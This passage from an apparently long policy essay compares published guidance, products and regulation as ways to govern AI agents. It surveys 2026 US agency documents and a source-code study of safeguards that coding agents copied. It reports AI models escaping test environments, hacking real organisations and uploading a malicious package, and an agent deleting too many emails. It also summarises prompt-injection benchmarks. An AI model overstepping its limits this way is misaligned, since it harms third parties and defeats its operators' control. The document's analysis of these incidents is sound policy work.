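Courts and insurers could use published guidance without any new law. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggests that agreed practices might inform contracts, insurance and how courts judge whether someone took enough care. For example, if most developers required approval for large payments, a company whose agent emptied a customer's account without asking would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. OpenAI said it hoped to start a discussion without steering it too strongly, and did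 not claim that its own seven practices were already agreed practices.

### Cover for engineers

Guidance may also help people who already want to be careful but have to persuade their managers. OpenAI's paper describes a hypothetical company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time and which keeps a few staff to handle those cases. A rare fault then takes down every copy of the chatbot at once, and loan approvals stop. Employees who foresaw this would have struggled to justify paying for extra staff, because nothing in daily operation showed the need. Monitoring can also be hard to justify. Having the same model check everything an agent writes can double the cost of running the agent, and OpenAI expected competing companies to cut back on monitoring to lower their prices.

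An engineer who asks for a safety precaution can cite OWASP's list to show that the concern is not just personal, and the argument is stronger if a customer's questionnaire uses the same list. But a manager can reply that competitors skip the precaution, and the guidance doesn't help the engineer answer that. OpenAI described how companies might all adopt unsupervised coding agents for fear of losing customers, even if each would have preferred to go slower. Published guidance gives these companies a common standard, but none of them can be sure that the others will follow it.

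This mechanism is plausible but hard to observe, because the arguments take place inside companies. Outsiders can more easily measure whether finished products follow the guidance.

### Why guidance should cause less acceleration

Publishing guidance does not make models more capable, put agents on anyone's computer, or bring in revenue to train the next model. An author can write useful guidance without staying at the frontier, and so avoids the pressure to release quickly that Shaya Zarkesh described at Anthropic. Authors can also leave out advice on building capable agents. OpenAI did so in 2023, though it said it did this because the methods were changing too fast to settle on best practices, not because it feared acceleration.

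The argument is weaker for engineering advice. Anthropic published *Building effective agents* on 19 December 2024. By 21 January 2025, Spring (2025), which maintains a widely used Java framework, had published working code for the guide's patterns. The code helped programmers build AI systems whether or not they were interested in safety.

Security guidance can also speed up adoption by reassuring buyers. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement among those who responded to NIST that security concerns were a barrier to adopting agents. Some of OWASP's supporters welcomed its list as an aid to adoption. Josh Devon, chief executive of Sondera, said that it would help businesses move from "cautious experimentation to confident, scalable deployment".

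Faster adoption may be worth accepting if the agents are better protected. But someone who chooses guidance to avoid acceleration should probably write about limits and failures rather than design patterns. Even a document that reassures some cautious buyers seems likely to contribute less to acceleration than a popular agent would.

### What the framework would lose without a product

In the case for guidance, publishing and selling are separate routes, but Anthropic's own framework depends heavily on its products. It illustrates human control with Claude Code, which could read files freely but had to ask before changing them, and transparency with the to-do list Claude Code shows while it works. For privacy, it describes MCP controls that let users grant access to information once or permanently, and let administrators choose which services their staff can connect. For security, it cites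 the classifiers that guard Claude, a team that monitors for malicious use, and Anthropic's review of the tools in its MCP directory. Only the alignment principle doesn't draw on a product. It relies on Anthropic's tests of models in extreme scenarios, which a company can run on a model without having customers.

If Anthropic sold no agent, its guidance would be left with the five principles and hypothetical examples. It would be much like OpenAI's 2023 paper, which relied mostly on invented cases and left the practical questions open. It could still supply vocabulary and ideas for regulators to borrow, but engineers would lose more, because "Keep humans in control" does not specify when an agent should stop and ask. A rule that an agent can read files but must ask before changing them is a design that other developers can copy.

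Anthropic could have drawn that line without selling anything, since an agent built for its own staff would have raised the same question. Other parts of its guidance need outside users, such as the figures on how often Claude checks in, which come from real use. Anthropic says it is still working out how much detail a progress display should show, because too little leaves users unable to judge the work and too much overwhelms them. It developed Plan Mode, a partial answer to OpenAI's question about rubber-stamping, for users who had begun to tune out repeated prompts.

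Product examples have drawbacks too. They go out of date, as happened when Anthropic changed the Claude Code default that the framework describes. They can also blur the difference between good practice and what the company already does. Almost all the safeguards described in the framework are ones that Claude already has.

An organization can write guidance on agents without selling them, as OWASP does. Its examples come from products made by Microsoft, Amazon, GitHub, Google and Replit, so it depended on those companies building the products and on the failures becoming public. In the catalogue compiled by Kumar and colleagues, 199 of the 487 records are vulnerabilities reported through responsible disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw so that the vendor can fix it. Outsiders can learn a lot from such reports about how agents fail, but much less about which safeguards worked or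 how often users approved an action without reading the request. OWASP's contributors include staff from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, who may know more, though their employers presumably limit what they can share.

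## The case for standards bodies and regulation

Popular products and published guidance influence developers who care what customers, competitors or experts think of them, but the developer most likely to cause harm may not care. Standards bodies and governments have a better chance of influencing that developer because they can impose consequences for ignoring a rule. They also don't sell agents, so they don't face commercial pressure to release one early.

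### Lifting up the floor

In April 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler warned in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, against relying on a race to the top. He accepts that competition produces some improvements. When a model's behaviour annoys customers, its maker hurries to fix it, and once one company finds a fix, its rivals have to find one too. But pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely. Adler calls the challenge of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices the "adoption problem". He wants to combine the race to the top with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum safety practices for all frontier developers. Competition can also be slow, since Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic.

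The least safe agent on the market matters because its failures can hurt people who never chose it. Suppose nine out of ten email agents ask before sending a message and the tenth does not. An attacker who hijacks the tenth can use it to send convincing requests for money to its user's colleagues, including those who chose a safer agent for themselves. Safer products from the other nine companies do little to protect these people. The tenth company may even win customers by interrupting them less, as some of Anthropic's rivals have won customers by blocking fewer biology questions.

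A rule that binds all ten companies removes that reward. If a manager objects that competitors skip a precaution, a careful engineer can answer that the rule requires them to take it too.

Dario Amodei wants regulation as well as a race to the top. In November 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). When the interviewer asked who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman, he replied that no one had. Earlier that year he had written in the *New York Times* against a Senate proposal to ban state AI regulation for ten years. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safety and regulation. By June Amodei was asking for mandatory tests that could keep a model off the market.

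Adler's floor and Amodei's tests both apply to companies that train the most capable models, but many companies that make agents don't train models. A start-up can rent a model, write a harness around it and decide for itself when the agent should ask for approval. A floor for frontier developers would make the rented model safer, but it wouldn't change the start-up's permission settings. Making the least safe agents safer also requires rules for the harness, or for the people who buy and use it.

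### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Most technical standards begin as advice. They gain force when someone with power over a company, such as a customer or a court, decides to use them.

NIST cannot order companies to follow its guidance, but federal agencies can require their contractors to follow it. Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors that hold certain sensitive information to meet NIST's SP 800-171 security requirements. Something similar could happen with AI. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. If those evaluations came to cover resistance to prompt injection, vendors would have to do well on them to sell to federal agencies.

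Private companies can also enforce standards through contracts, without any government. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote a security standard for handling card data and enforce it through their contracts with banks, which pass the requirements on to shops. A shop that wants to take cards has to comply, even where no law mentions the standard. Card companies could set conditions for agents that spend money in the same way.

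An insurer can charge more, or refuse cover, when a customer lacks a safeguard. Insurers that cover cyberattacks commonly ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. They could also ask whether the company's AI agents need approval for large payments. But insurers need records of past losses to set sensible prices, and AI agents have not been in use for long.

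Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, but it is not conclusive. In 1928 two American tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost their coal barges in a storm after missing weather warnings that working radios would have picked up. Only one tug line routinely supplied radios to its tugs, but in 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may take less care than prudence requires. A published standard can help a court reach the same conclusion about AI agents, because it shows that experts knew of a precaution and thought it practical.

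Following a standard can also protect a defendant. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. The law gives companies a reason to adopt NIST's framework without requiring them to.

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. Legislators write the general duty and leave the details to standards bodies. This can delay the law. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, and they missed their 2025 deadline, which was one of the main reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

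In all these cases, whoever writes the standard needs neither a product nor the power to punish anyone, but the text must be precise enough for others to check whether an agent complies. A buyer can write "the agent must ask before any payment above $500" into a contract and test the agent against it, which would be much harder to do with "keep humans in control".

### What American agencies published in 2026

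NIST has done most of the American government's work on standards for agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in the Federal Register on 8 January, and Anthropic answered it in March. *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a summary from the American National Standards Institute, gives 9 March as the deadline for replies, which CAISI also wanted to use to develop ways of measuring agents' security.

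On 17 February, before the deadline, the centre launched a wider programme. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work. NIST will help industry develop agent standards and will promote American leadership in international standards bodies. It will encourage open-source protocols for agents. It will also support research on agent security and agent identity, which concerns how a computer system can tell which agent is acting and on whose authority.

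Besides promoting safety, NIST wants businesses and the public to adopt agents with confidence, and it warns that a lack of trust could hold adoption back. It also wants to cement American dominance in AI. According to its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency is developing security evaluations partly so that consumers can compare products. Buyers have no independent score for prompt injection, which limits competition on safety, and these evaluations could provide one. A government laboratory is a natural place to produce such a score, since it doesn't sell any of the agents on the list.

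More specific documents followed in the autumn. On 27 October, Booth (2026) and three NIST colleagues set out principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on NIST's cybersecurity blog. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to limit them. It focuses on agents and includes a separate index of attacks on them. NIST says the shared terms should inform other standards and practice guides. The draft is open for public comment until 18 December.

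| Date in 2026 | What the agencies published | Form | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Questions about agent security | Request for information | None, and replies were optional |
| 17 February | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme announcement | None |
| 16 October | Practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing | Joint guidance from three agencies | None |
| 27 October | Agent identity tenets | Blog post | None |
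| 2 November | Findings of a May workshop on AI incidents | NIST internal report | None |
| 9 November | Taxonomy of attacks and mitigations | Draft for public comment | None |

The autumn documents use "super intelligence", or "SI", where the earlier ones use "artificial intelligence". On 29 September, President Trump signed an order replacing the old term (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one. An "SI agent" in a NIST document is therefore an ordinary AI agent, and the term doesn't imply greater capability. CAISI, which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

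The lack of legal force is deliberate. When the institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). On the day Trump signed the order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", the vice president also argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Technology executives signed a separate accord that day (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). So if these texts become binding soon, it will probably be through buyers, insurers, courts or states.

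### From disclosure to guidance in eleven weeks

Critics of standards bodies and regulation often say that institutions move too slowly for AI. Events in the summer of 2026 tested that criticism, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

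Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September, and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

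By 16 October three American agencies had responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for helping civilian agencies and critical infrastructure. In a press release four days later, NSA (2026) said that the agencies strongly encouraged every organisation using the technology to adopt the practices.

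Three agencies issued joint guidance eleven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, which is quick. There are two likely reasons for the speed, and neither would do much to speed up a binding rule. First, the agencies had material to build on. The practices draw on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance, and NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants, on 14 May, before the disclosures began. Second, voluntary advice doesn't have to go through the procedures that a regulation does. Even so, NIST took until 2 November, nearly six months, to publish its report on the workshop, and according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency has yet to revise its general guidelines on incident response.

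The agencies also partly filled a gap that Anthropic had pointed out to NIST in March, which was harm that involves no attacker. The October document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's stated or implied limits. It excludes actions that result from prompt injection. The definition clearly covers a model that breaks out of a test, but it may not cover Anthropic's example of an agent that deleted too many emails, because that agent was trying to follow an instruction.

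The agencies could also respond only to what the companies told them. CyberScoop reports that many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Notifying the government is one of the ten practices, all of which are optional. California's SB 53, the transparency law that Anthropic supported, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition concentrates on severe harm, so a break-in that hurt nobody may fall outside it. Adler's argument applies especially to reporting, because companies have less reason to volunteer information the more they have to hide.

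### Advice and law outside the United States

Cyber agencies in five countries give users much more cautious advice than NIST's initiative does. On 21 July, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), written with agencies in Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest that organisations consider whether a repetitive process is needed before handing it to an agent.

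The document is advisory. It also fits poorly with other American policy, since CISA and the NSA helped write it while NIST was working to build confidence in agents. The two positions are compatible if better standards gradually increase the number of tasks that count as low-risk. Until then, a company that connects an agent to its customer database can find support from one part of the government and a warning from another. In a lawsuit, the warning might matter more, because a customer whose data leaked could point out that six security agencies had advised against doing this.

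In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make named people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It advises them to choose checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as before an irreversible one. This is closer than most official texts come to a rule like "ask a person before changing files". Compliance is voluntary, though an organisation remains legally responsible for what its agents do.

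The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it has no separate category for agents and mostly sorts systems by their purpose. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk and would eventually have to meet the oversight duty, while the same harness with a different prompt could file expense claims without meeting it. Sorting by purpose suits software with one function but fits a general-purpose agent badly, because the user may have it file receipts one day and rank candidates the next.

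The Act also regulates the models that agents are built on. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaching them a year later. For now, European law regulates companies that train frontier models more heavily than companies that build agents on top of them.

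### Licensing without published rules

In 2026 the American government also showed that it could control releases without passing a law. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but expressly did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

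No earlier intervention in the field took effect so quickly. Anthropic had to act within days, and no customer or rival could have forced it to. This is strong evidence that governments have some power over frontier developers.

It was a poor way to set a norm, however, because other developers need to know the criteria to follow them. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A company that wants to satisfy the government can ask officials privately, which favours companies with good contacts. Amodei's June proposal would give the government a similar power to block models, but with independent testers and four named dangers, so developers would know in advance what they had to pass. In both cases the power applies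 only to models, so nobody needs permission to build a careless harness around a model that the government has already let through.

### A directive that changed practice

In email security, a government has measurably changed what organisations do without selling them anything. Email was designed without a reliable check on the sender, so a criminal could send a message that appeared to come from a tax authority. The DMARC standard helps prevent this. The owner of a domain, such as an agency's web address, publishes a record specifying whether other mail servers should deliver and report messages that fail an authentication check, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

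A group of companies including PayPal, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced DMARC in 2012. NIST recommended it in guidance on trustworthy email in 2016, but most federal agencies still did not use it a year later.

On 16 October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01. It gave federal civilian agencies 90 days to publish a DMARC record for their main domains, and one year to move to the strictest setting, which rejects forged messages. Federal law requires those agencies to follow such directives. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

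Agari, an email-security company that sold DMARC services, tracked the results. About a fifth of the federal domains had a DMARC record when the directive came out. A year later more than four-fifths had one, and about three-quarters had reached the strictest setting. Most large American companies, which the directive did not cover, had still not reached that setting. The comparison is rough, since companies often have more complicated email systems than agencies do. But when the directive came out, the standard had been available for five years and NIST had recommended it for one. Adoption by agencies jumped within a year of the directive, so the directive almost certainly caused most of the increase.

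The department took a standard that companies with large email services had designed and tested, and made it compulsory. This supports a modest version of the case for regulation, in which the rule-maker needs no product of its own because others have already found a rule that works.

This case was unusually easy, partly because the department was giving orders to other parts of the same government, not to private companies that could sue or lobby against them. Compliance was also easy to check, since anyone can look up a domain's DMARC record in seconds. There is no such public record of whether an AI agent asks its user before deleting a file, so a directive about agents would work better if it covered something an auditor could inspect, such as a log of every approval and who gave it. NIST's work on agent identity could eventually supply the text for part of such a directive.

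A directive of this kind binds only federal agencies, but it could also change the products other customers get. An agent vendor that had to add an approval log for the government would have little reason to remove it for everyone else.

### Who has the knowledge

Officials who don't build agents may write rules that don't work, and there are signs that expertise in Washington is limited. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups on security. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the project did not include CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. Twelve days later CISA put its name to the joint practices on incidents, so the government had the relevant specialists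 but had apparently left them out of its task force.

Standards bodies deal with their lack of expertise by asking experts, as NIST did in January. This works better for engineering questions than for questions about users, such as how many prompts people will read before they start clicking "approve" automatically, because the companies hold most of the data on users. A government could demand that data, but American agencies have so far only requested it. CyberScoop reports a similar concentration in model testing outside government, where critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research.

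The opposite worry is that companies will supply too much of the expertise. NIST's initiative is meant to be "industry-led", and the firms with the most staff can send the most people to meetings and comment on the most drafts. They will tend to recommend what their own products already do. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further after Anthropic publicised an AI-driven cyberattack in November 2025. Rogelberg reports that he accused people seeking "regulatory capture" of using dubious studies to frighten legislators into banning open-source models. Meta had a commercial interest in open models at the time, and his accusation isn't evidence that the attack was exaggerated.

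This risk is greater when a rule is expensive to follow. A large company might welcome a licence that requires months of testing because it can keep small competitors out, but an approval prompt before a payment is easy for anyone to build. DMARC and the card companies' standard came from large companies with an interest in the outcome, yet both made it harder to defraud people who had no say in them. Industry-written rules are less worrying when they are cheap to follow, published and open to checks by outsiders. Open consultation also helps, since an independent group like OWASP can comment on NIST's draft taxonomy as easily as Google can, if its volunteers have time.

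### Rules stop at borders

A national rule doesn't reach every developer. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, which gives it some influence abroad, since a vendor may prefer to build one version of its agent for all markets. Any law is much harder to apply to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A developer can put such a model in a harness with no safeguards on a private computer, and no regulator will know. If the Chinese model GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting security flaws, rules that cover only American companies miss part of the danger.

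Governments also work against one another's rules. According to ETCentric, the American centre's 2025 aims included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre is also supposed to lead in the international bodies where countries would agree on shared standards for agents. The five countries behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI* cooperate more easily, but they are close intelligence allies, and they agreed on advice, which is much easier for a government to accept than a law.

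Buyers can apply a standard across borders where governments can't. A multinational bank that requires its suppliers to follow the ETSI standard will apply it in Singapore and São Paulo as well as in Paris. The requirement affects companies that want large customers, including some in countries with no AI law. It doesn't affect a developer who gives away an unsafe agent, and governments have few tools beyond criminal law to deal with that developer.

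## What competitors copy from a widely used agent

The case for shipping an agent depends on rivals copying its safeguards, and outsiders can partly check whether they do because many coding agents are open source. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026. They found that rivals had copied Claude Code, in places word for word, but had mostly taken its ways of extending and configuring the agent. Safeguards spread less evenly, and one agent's developers deliberately left out a sandbox.

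### Reading the code of eleven agents

Four of the agents come from companies that train their own models: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. The other seven are open-source projects. They include mini-SWE-agent, a university research tool with a core of about 100 lines, and Hermes, OpenCode and Pi, which many programmers have adopted. Barbaste and colleagues read roughly four million lines of code and compared the agents on seven points, including permissions. They did not run the agents on a common set of tasks, so the study covers which safeguards exist but not how well they work.

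An April edition of the study covered eight of the agents. The researchers compared their April copies of those eight with the July versions to see what each team had changed.

Claude Code is hard to compare with other agents because Anthropic does not publish its source. The researchers used a copy that had circulated publicly since March 2026, and they call this the weakest link in reproducing their work. They had no newer source, so they could detect rivals becoming more like Claude Code but not the reverse. They also admit mistakes in the April edition, such as naming the wrong language for Codex's permission rules. Some apparent changes between April and July may be features they missed the first time.

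### What rivals took

The clearest example of copying is hooks, which are points where the harness runs a script the user wrote, such as just before the agent uses a tool. The script can block the action, so a company could use a hook to keep an agent out of its payroll folder. Codex adopted Claude Code's names for these points almost word for word, including "PreToolUse" and "PermissionRequest", and added one of its own.

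Codex can import a user's saved Claude Code sessions and offers to translate Claude Code settings into its own format. OpenHands reads plugins written for Claude Code. OpenCode searches the folder where Claude Code users keep their skills, which are sets of instructions and scripts that teach an agent how to do a particular kind of task.

| Feature | Agents that had it in July 2026 | Sign of copying |
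|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Nine of eleven | Codex uses nearly the same names as Claude Code |
| Skills | Nine of eleven | OpenCode loads skills from Claude Code's folder |
| MCP | Eight of eleven | All of them follow one published specification |
| Read-only planning mode | All four model-makers' agents, up from two in April | Codex's version resembles Claude Code's |
| A model that reviews approval requests | Claude Code, Codex and, as an option, Hermes | A comment in Hermes's code credits Codex |

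In April, six of the eight agents supported skills and six supported MCP. The July counts are higher only because the sample added Hermes, OpenCode and Pi, all of which support skills and two of which support MCP. Both conventions had therefore already spread by April, and the study did not record that spread as it happened.

Rivals have an obvious motive for this kind of copying, because a programmer who has spent months writing skills and settings for Claude Code will be less reluctant to switch to a product that can read those files. Copying also helps safety when customers have written their own rules in the copied format. A company with a script that blocks access to payroll should be able to use it in Codex with little rewriting. But a hook does nothing until somebody writes a script for it, so copying hooks gave Codex's users a way to enforce rules without supplying any.

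Two of the copied features do limit what an agent does. One is a read-only planning mode like Claude Code's Plan Mode. The other is a model that reviews actions the user would otherwise have to approve. Claude Code was the only agent in the April sample with such a model. Codex's new Guardian does this review in a separate session and refuses the action if the check times out or returns a garbled answer. Hermes has an optional version in which a model answers "approve", "deny" or "escalate". Its programmers credit Codex for the idea, so the feature may have passed from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to an open-source project.

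Both features save the user time, which fits the earlier argument that safeguards spread best when customers like them. But the reviewing model spread because it replaces questions to the user, so the industry may be converging on fewer human approvals.

Written rules against committing changes, which means recording them in a project's permanent history, became rarer over the same three months. Codex's newest instructions to its models no longer include one, and OpenAI controls commits with a setting instead. Mistral removed a "Never Commit" rule from its agent's instructions. Barbaste and colleagues interpret this as companies moving policy out of instructions and into configuration, where the software can enforce it. That may well be an improvement, but it also makes the precaution easier for a vendor or user to switch off.

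### What they left behind

Isolation spread much less than hooks. Codex and Gemini CLI have sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, while Claude Code offers one as an option. Five of the eleven agents, including OpenCode, have no built-in sandbox. By default, OpenCode also allows most actions inside the user's project folder, but it asks the user before reaching outside that folder, before reading files that usually hold passwords, and when the agent seems stuck in a loop. Its developers have written a second permission system that denies actions unless a rule allows them, so this default may change.

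Pi's developers decided against building in a sandbox because, according to its security documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi runs its built-in tools with all of the user's permissions, and users who want isolation can add it as an extension. Hermes has no operating-system isolation of its own either, but it can run its commands in an outside environment such as a container. It also blocks twelve kinds of catastrophic command, such as erasing a disk, even after the user has turned off the other checks. None of the other ten agents seems to have made this precaution so hard to bypass, although it would take little work to copy.

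Programming effort explains some of the difference. Barbaste and colleagues describe sandboxing as one of the most laborious features to program, at thousands of lines of code. But program size does not fully explain the difference, since Hermes and OpenCode are among the largest programs in the study.

Strict safeguards can also make an agent less useful. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in 23 coding tasks and ran six agents with particular safeguards on and off, using the same model each time. Blocking unauthorised network access reduced the success rate of attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the agents' score on legitimate work fell by 24.5 percentage points. Read-only mode lowered that score by 34 points, which is unsurprising because most of the tasks required changing files. A vendor that made either setting the default would lose customers to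 competitors that did not.

Zhu and colleagues also surveyed 40 coding agents, using material collected through August 2026. Two researchers and three language models separately rated each agent on ten security features, and further discussion settled the cases without a majority. The team confirmed that the feature was present in 205 of the 400 agent-feature pairs and absent in 83, and could not tell in the other 112.

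One of the ten features, automatic approval, removes a safeguard. The survey confirms 175 protections among the other nine, and users have to switch on 83 of them. The clearest example is read-only mode, which is off by default in 30 of the 31 agents that have it. Competitors have copied the planning mode as an optional feature.

Automatic approval is better evidence of a shared norm. Of the 30 agents that offer some form of it, 26 leave it off until the user turns it on, so asking first was close to a common default among coding agents in August. Anthropic's decision to start Claude Code, the best-known agent, in auto mode may now weaken a norm that most of its competitors follow.

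Copying an agent's format does not copy its protections. *HarnessSafe* (2026) scored seven agents on attacks hidden in things that an agent keeps or reuses, such as memory, skills and tools. Codex came first overall with 62.3 and Claude Code second with 58.7, while OpenCode scored 48.4 and Hermes 44.5. But on attacks through skills, Claude Code led with 70.0 and Codex came last with 47.0, so a skill that works in both agents can be more dangerous in one of them.

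### Disclosure has spread least

A company can copy a rival's openness about safety as well as its software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives an idea of how often this had happened by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, using public documents and without testing the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four entries drew substantive comments.

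Claude Code was the only agent in the survey with public information in all eight safety fields. The other agents had 135 blank fields in total. Agents that businesses use to automate office work had the highest share of blank fields, at 66%, and chat assistants had the lowest, at 44%. A filled field means only that the company disclosed something, which might be unflattering. Even so, most of the industry had not followed Anthropic's example.

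The same survey found sandboxing or similar isolation documented for nine agents, fewer than half of the 20 that supported MCP. Developers have a commercial reason to advertise MCP support and less reason to describe their sandboxes, so the true number is probably higher than nine. The figures are also a year old, but in Zhu and colleagues' more recent sample, raters still could not settle 53% of the questions about closed-source agents, compared with 16% for open-source ones.

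OpenAI also has a safeguard that competitors did not copy. ChatGPT's agent attaches a cryptographic signature to the requests it sends to websites, so that a site can confirm where a visitor came from. None of the other 29 agents did this, and six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT has far more users than any coding agent, so popularity alone did not make the practice spread. The signature mainly benefits website owners, who do not choose which agents visit them.

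### Imitation, convergence and shared ancestry

Two agents can have the same feature because one team copied the other or because both teams solved the same problem in the obvious way. Barbaste and colleagues found that eight agents let a main agent delegate work to subagents, and they regard this as largely independent invention. A read-only mode is a similarly natural idea, since any programmer who has watched an agent rewrite the wrong file might think of making it plan first.

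Arbitrary details are better evidence of copying because developers working independently are unlikely to choose the same ones. A hook doesn't have to be called "PreToolUse". Mistral Vibe calls the equivalent point "before_tool", and OpenCode uses "tool.execute.before". Codex uses nearly all of Claude Code's names, which is hard to explain except by imitation. OpenHands uses the same words with different punctuation, which also suggests copying. Mistral may have borrowed the idea and renamed it, or may have arrived at it independently, and we can't tell which from the names.

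Two agents can also share a safeguard because one was built from the other's code. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, notes that Alibaba's Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI's code. A safeguard that Qwen Code inherited reflects one decision at Google and perhaps another at Alibaba to keep it. Both agents are in Zhu and colleagues' sample of 40, so a simple count of agents with an inherited feature overstates how many developers chose it independently.

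Rivals may also have learned from Claude Code's leaked source rather than from its success with customers. The leak came just before the three months that the study covers. Within days, a community project called Claw Code rebuilt the architecture and gathered around 100,000 stars on GitHub. Rivals did not need the leak to copy hook names and skills folders, which any user can see, but it could have helped them copy internal designs, such as how Claude Code divides work between fixed rules and a reviewing model.

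Better evidence is available for the open-source agents because their developers keep a dated record of every change, often with the discussion that led to it. A researcher could check whether teams added a feature within weeks of a rival's release and whether anyone mentioned the rival. Interviews would help with the closed agents. Barbaste and colleagues recommend interviews to answer a related question, whether the makers of these agents followed Anthropic's published engineering advice or reached the same conclusions independently.

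Auto mode is a clearer test of whether competitors copy Claude Code, because Anthropic has reversed a default that most of them shared. If many of them make the same change within a few months, and their developers cite Claude Code as a reason, that would show that a popular product can change defaults across the industry. If they keep asking users for permission before acting, the common default probably came from a shared view of the risk. A few switches would be weak evidence of copying, since every vendor hears complaints about constant prompts and might switch for that reason.

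### MCP after Anthropic

MCP is the clearest example of a company's work spreading beyond its own products. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024. A year later, Model Context Protocol (2025) reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits and 10,000 active servers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, all made by Anthropic's competitors, supported it. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the number of developers is far smaller, but support from direct rivals is stronger evidence of adoption.

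The Agentic AI Foundation has owned MCP since 9 December 2025. It is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software. IT Brief New Zealand's *Anthropic donates MCP to new Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as co-founders, with backing from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others. According to Agentic AI Foundation (2025), the first projects also included Block's agent goose and AGENTS.md, a format for files that tell coding agents how to work on a project.

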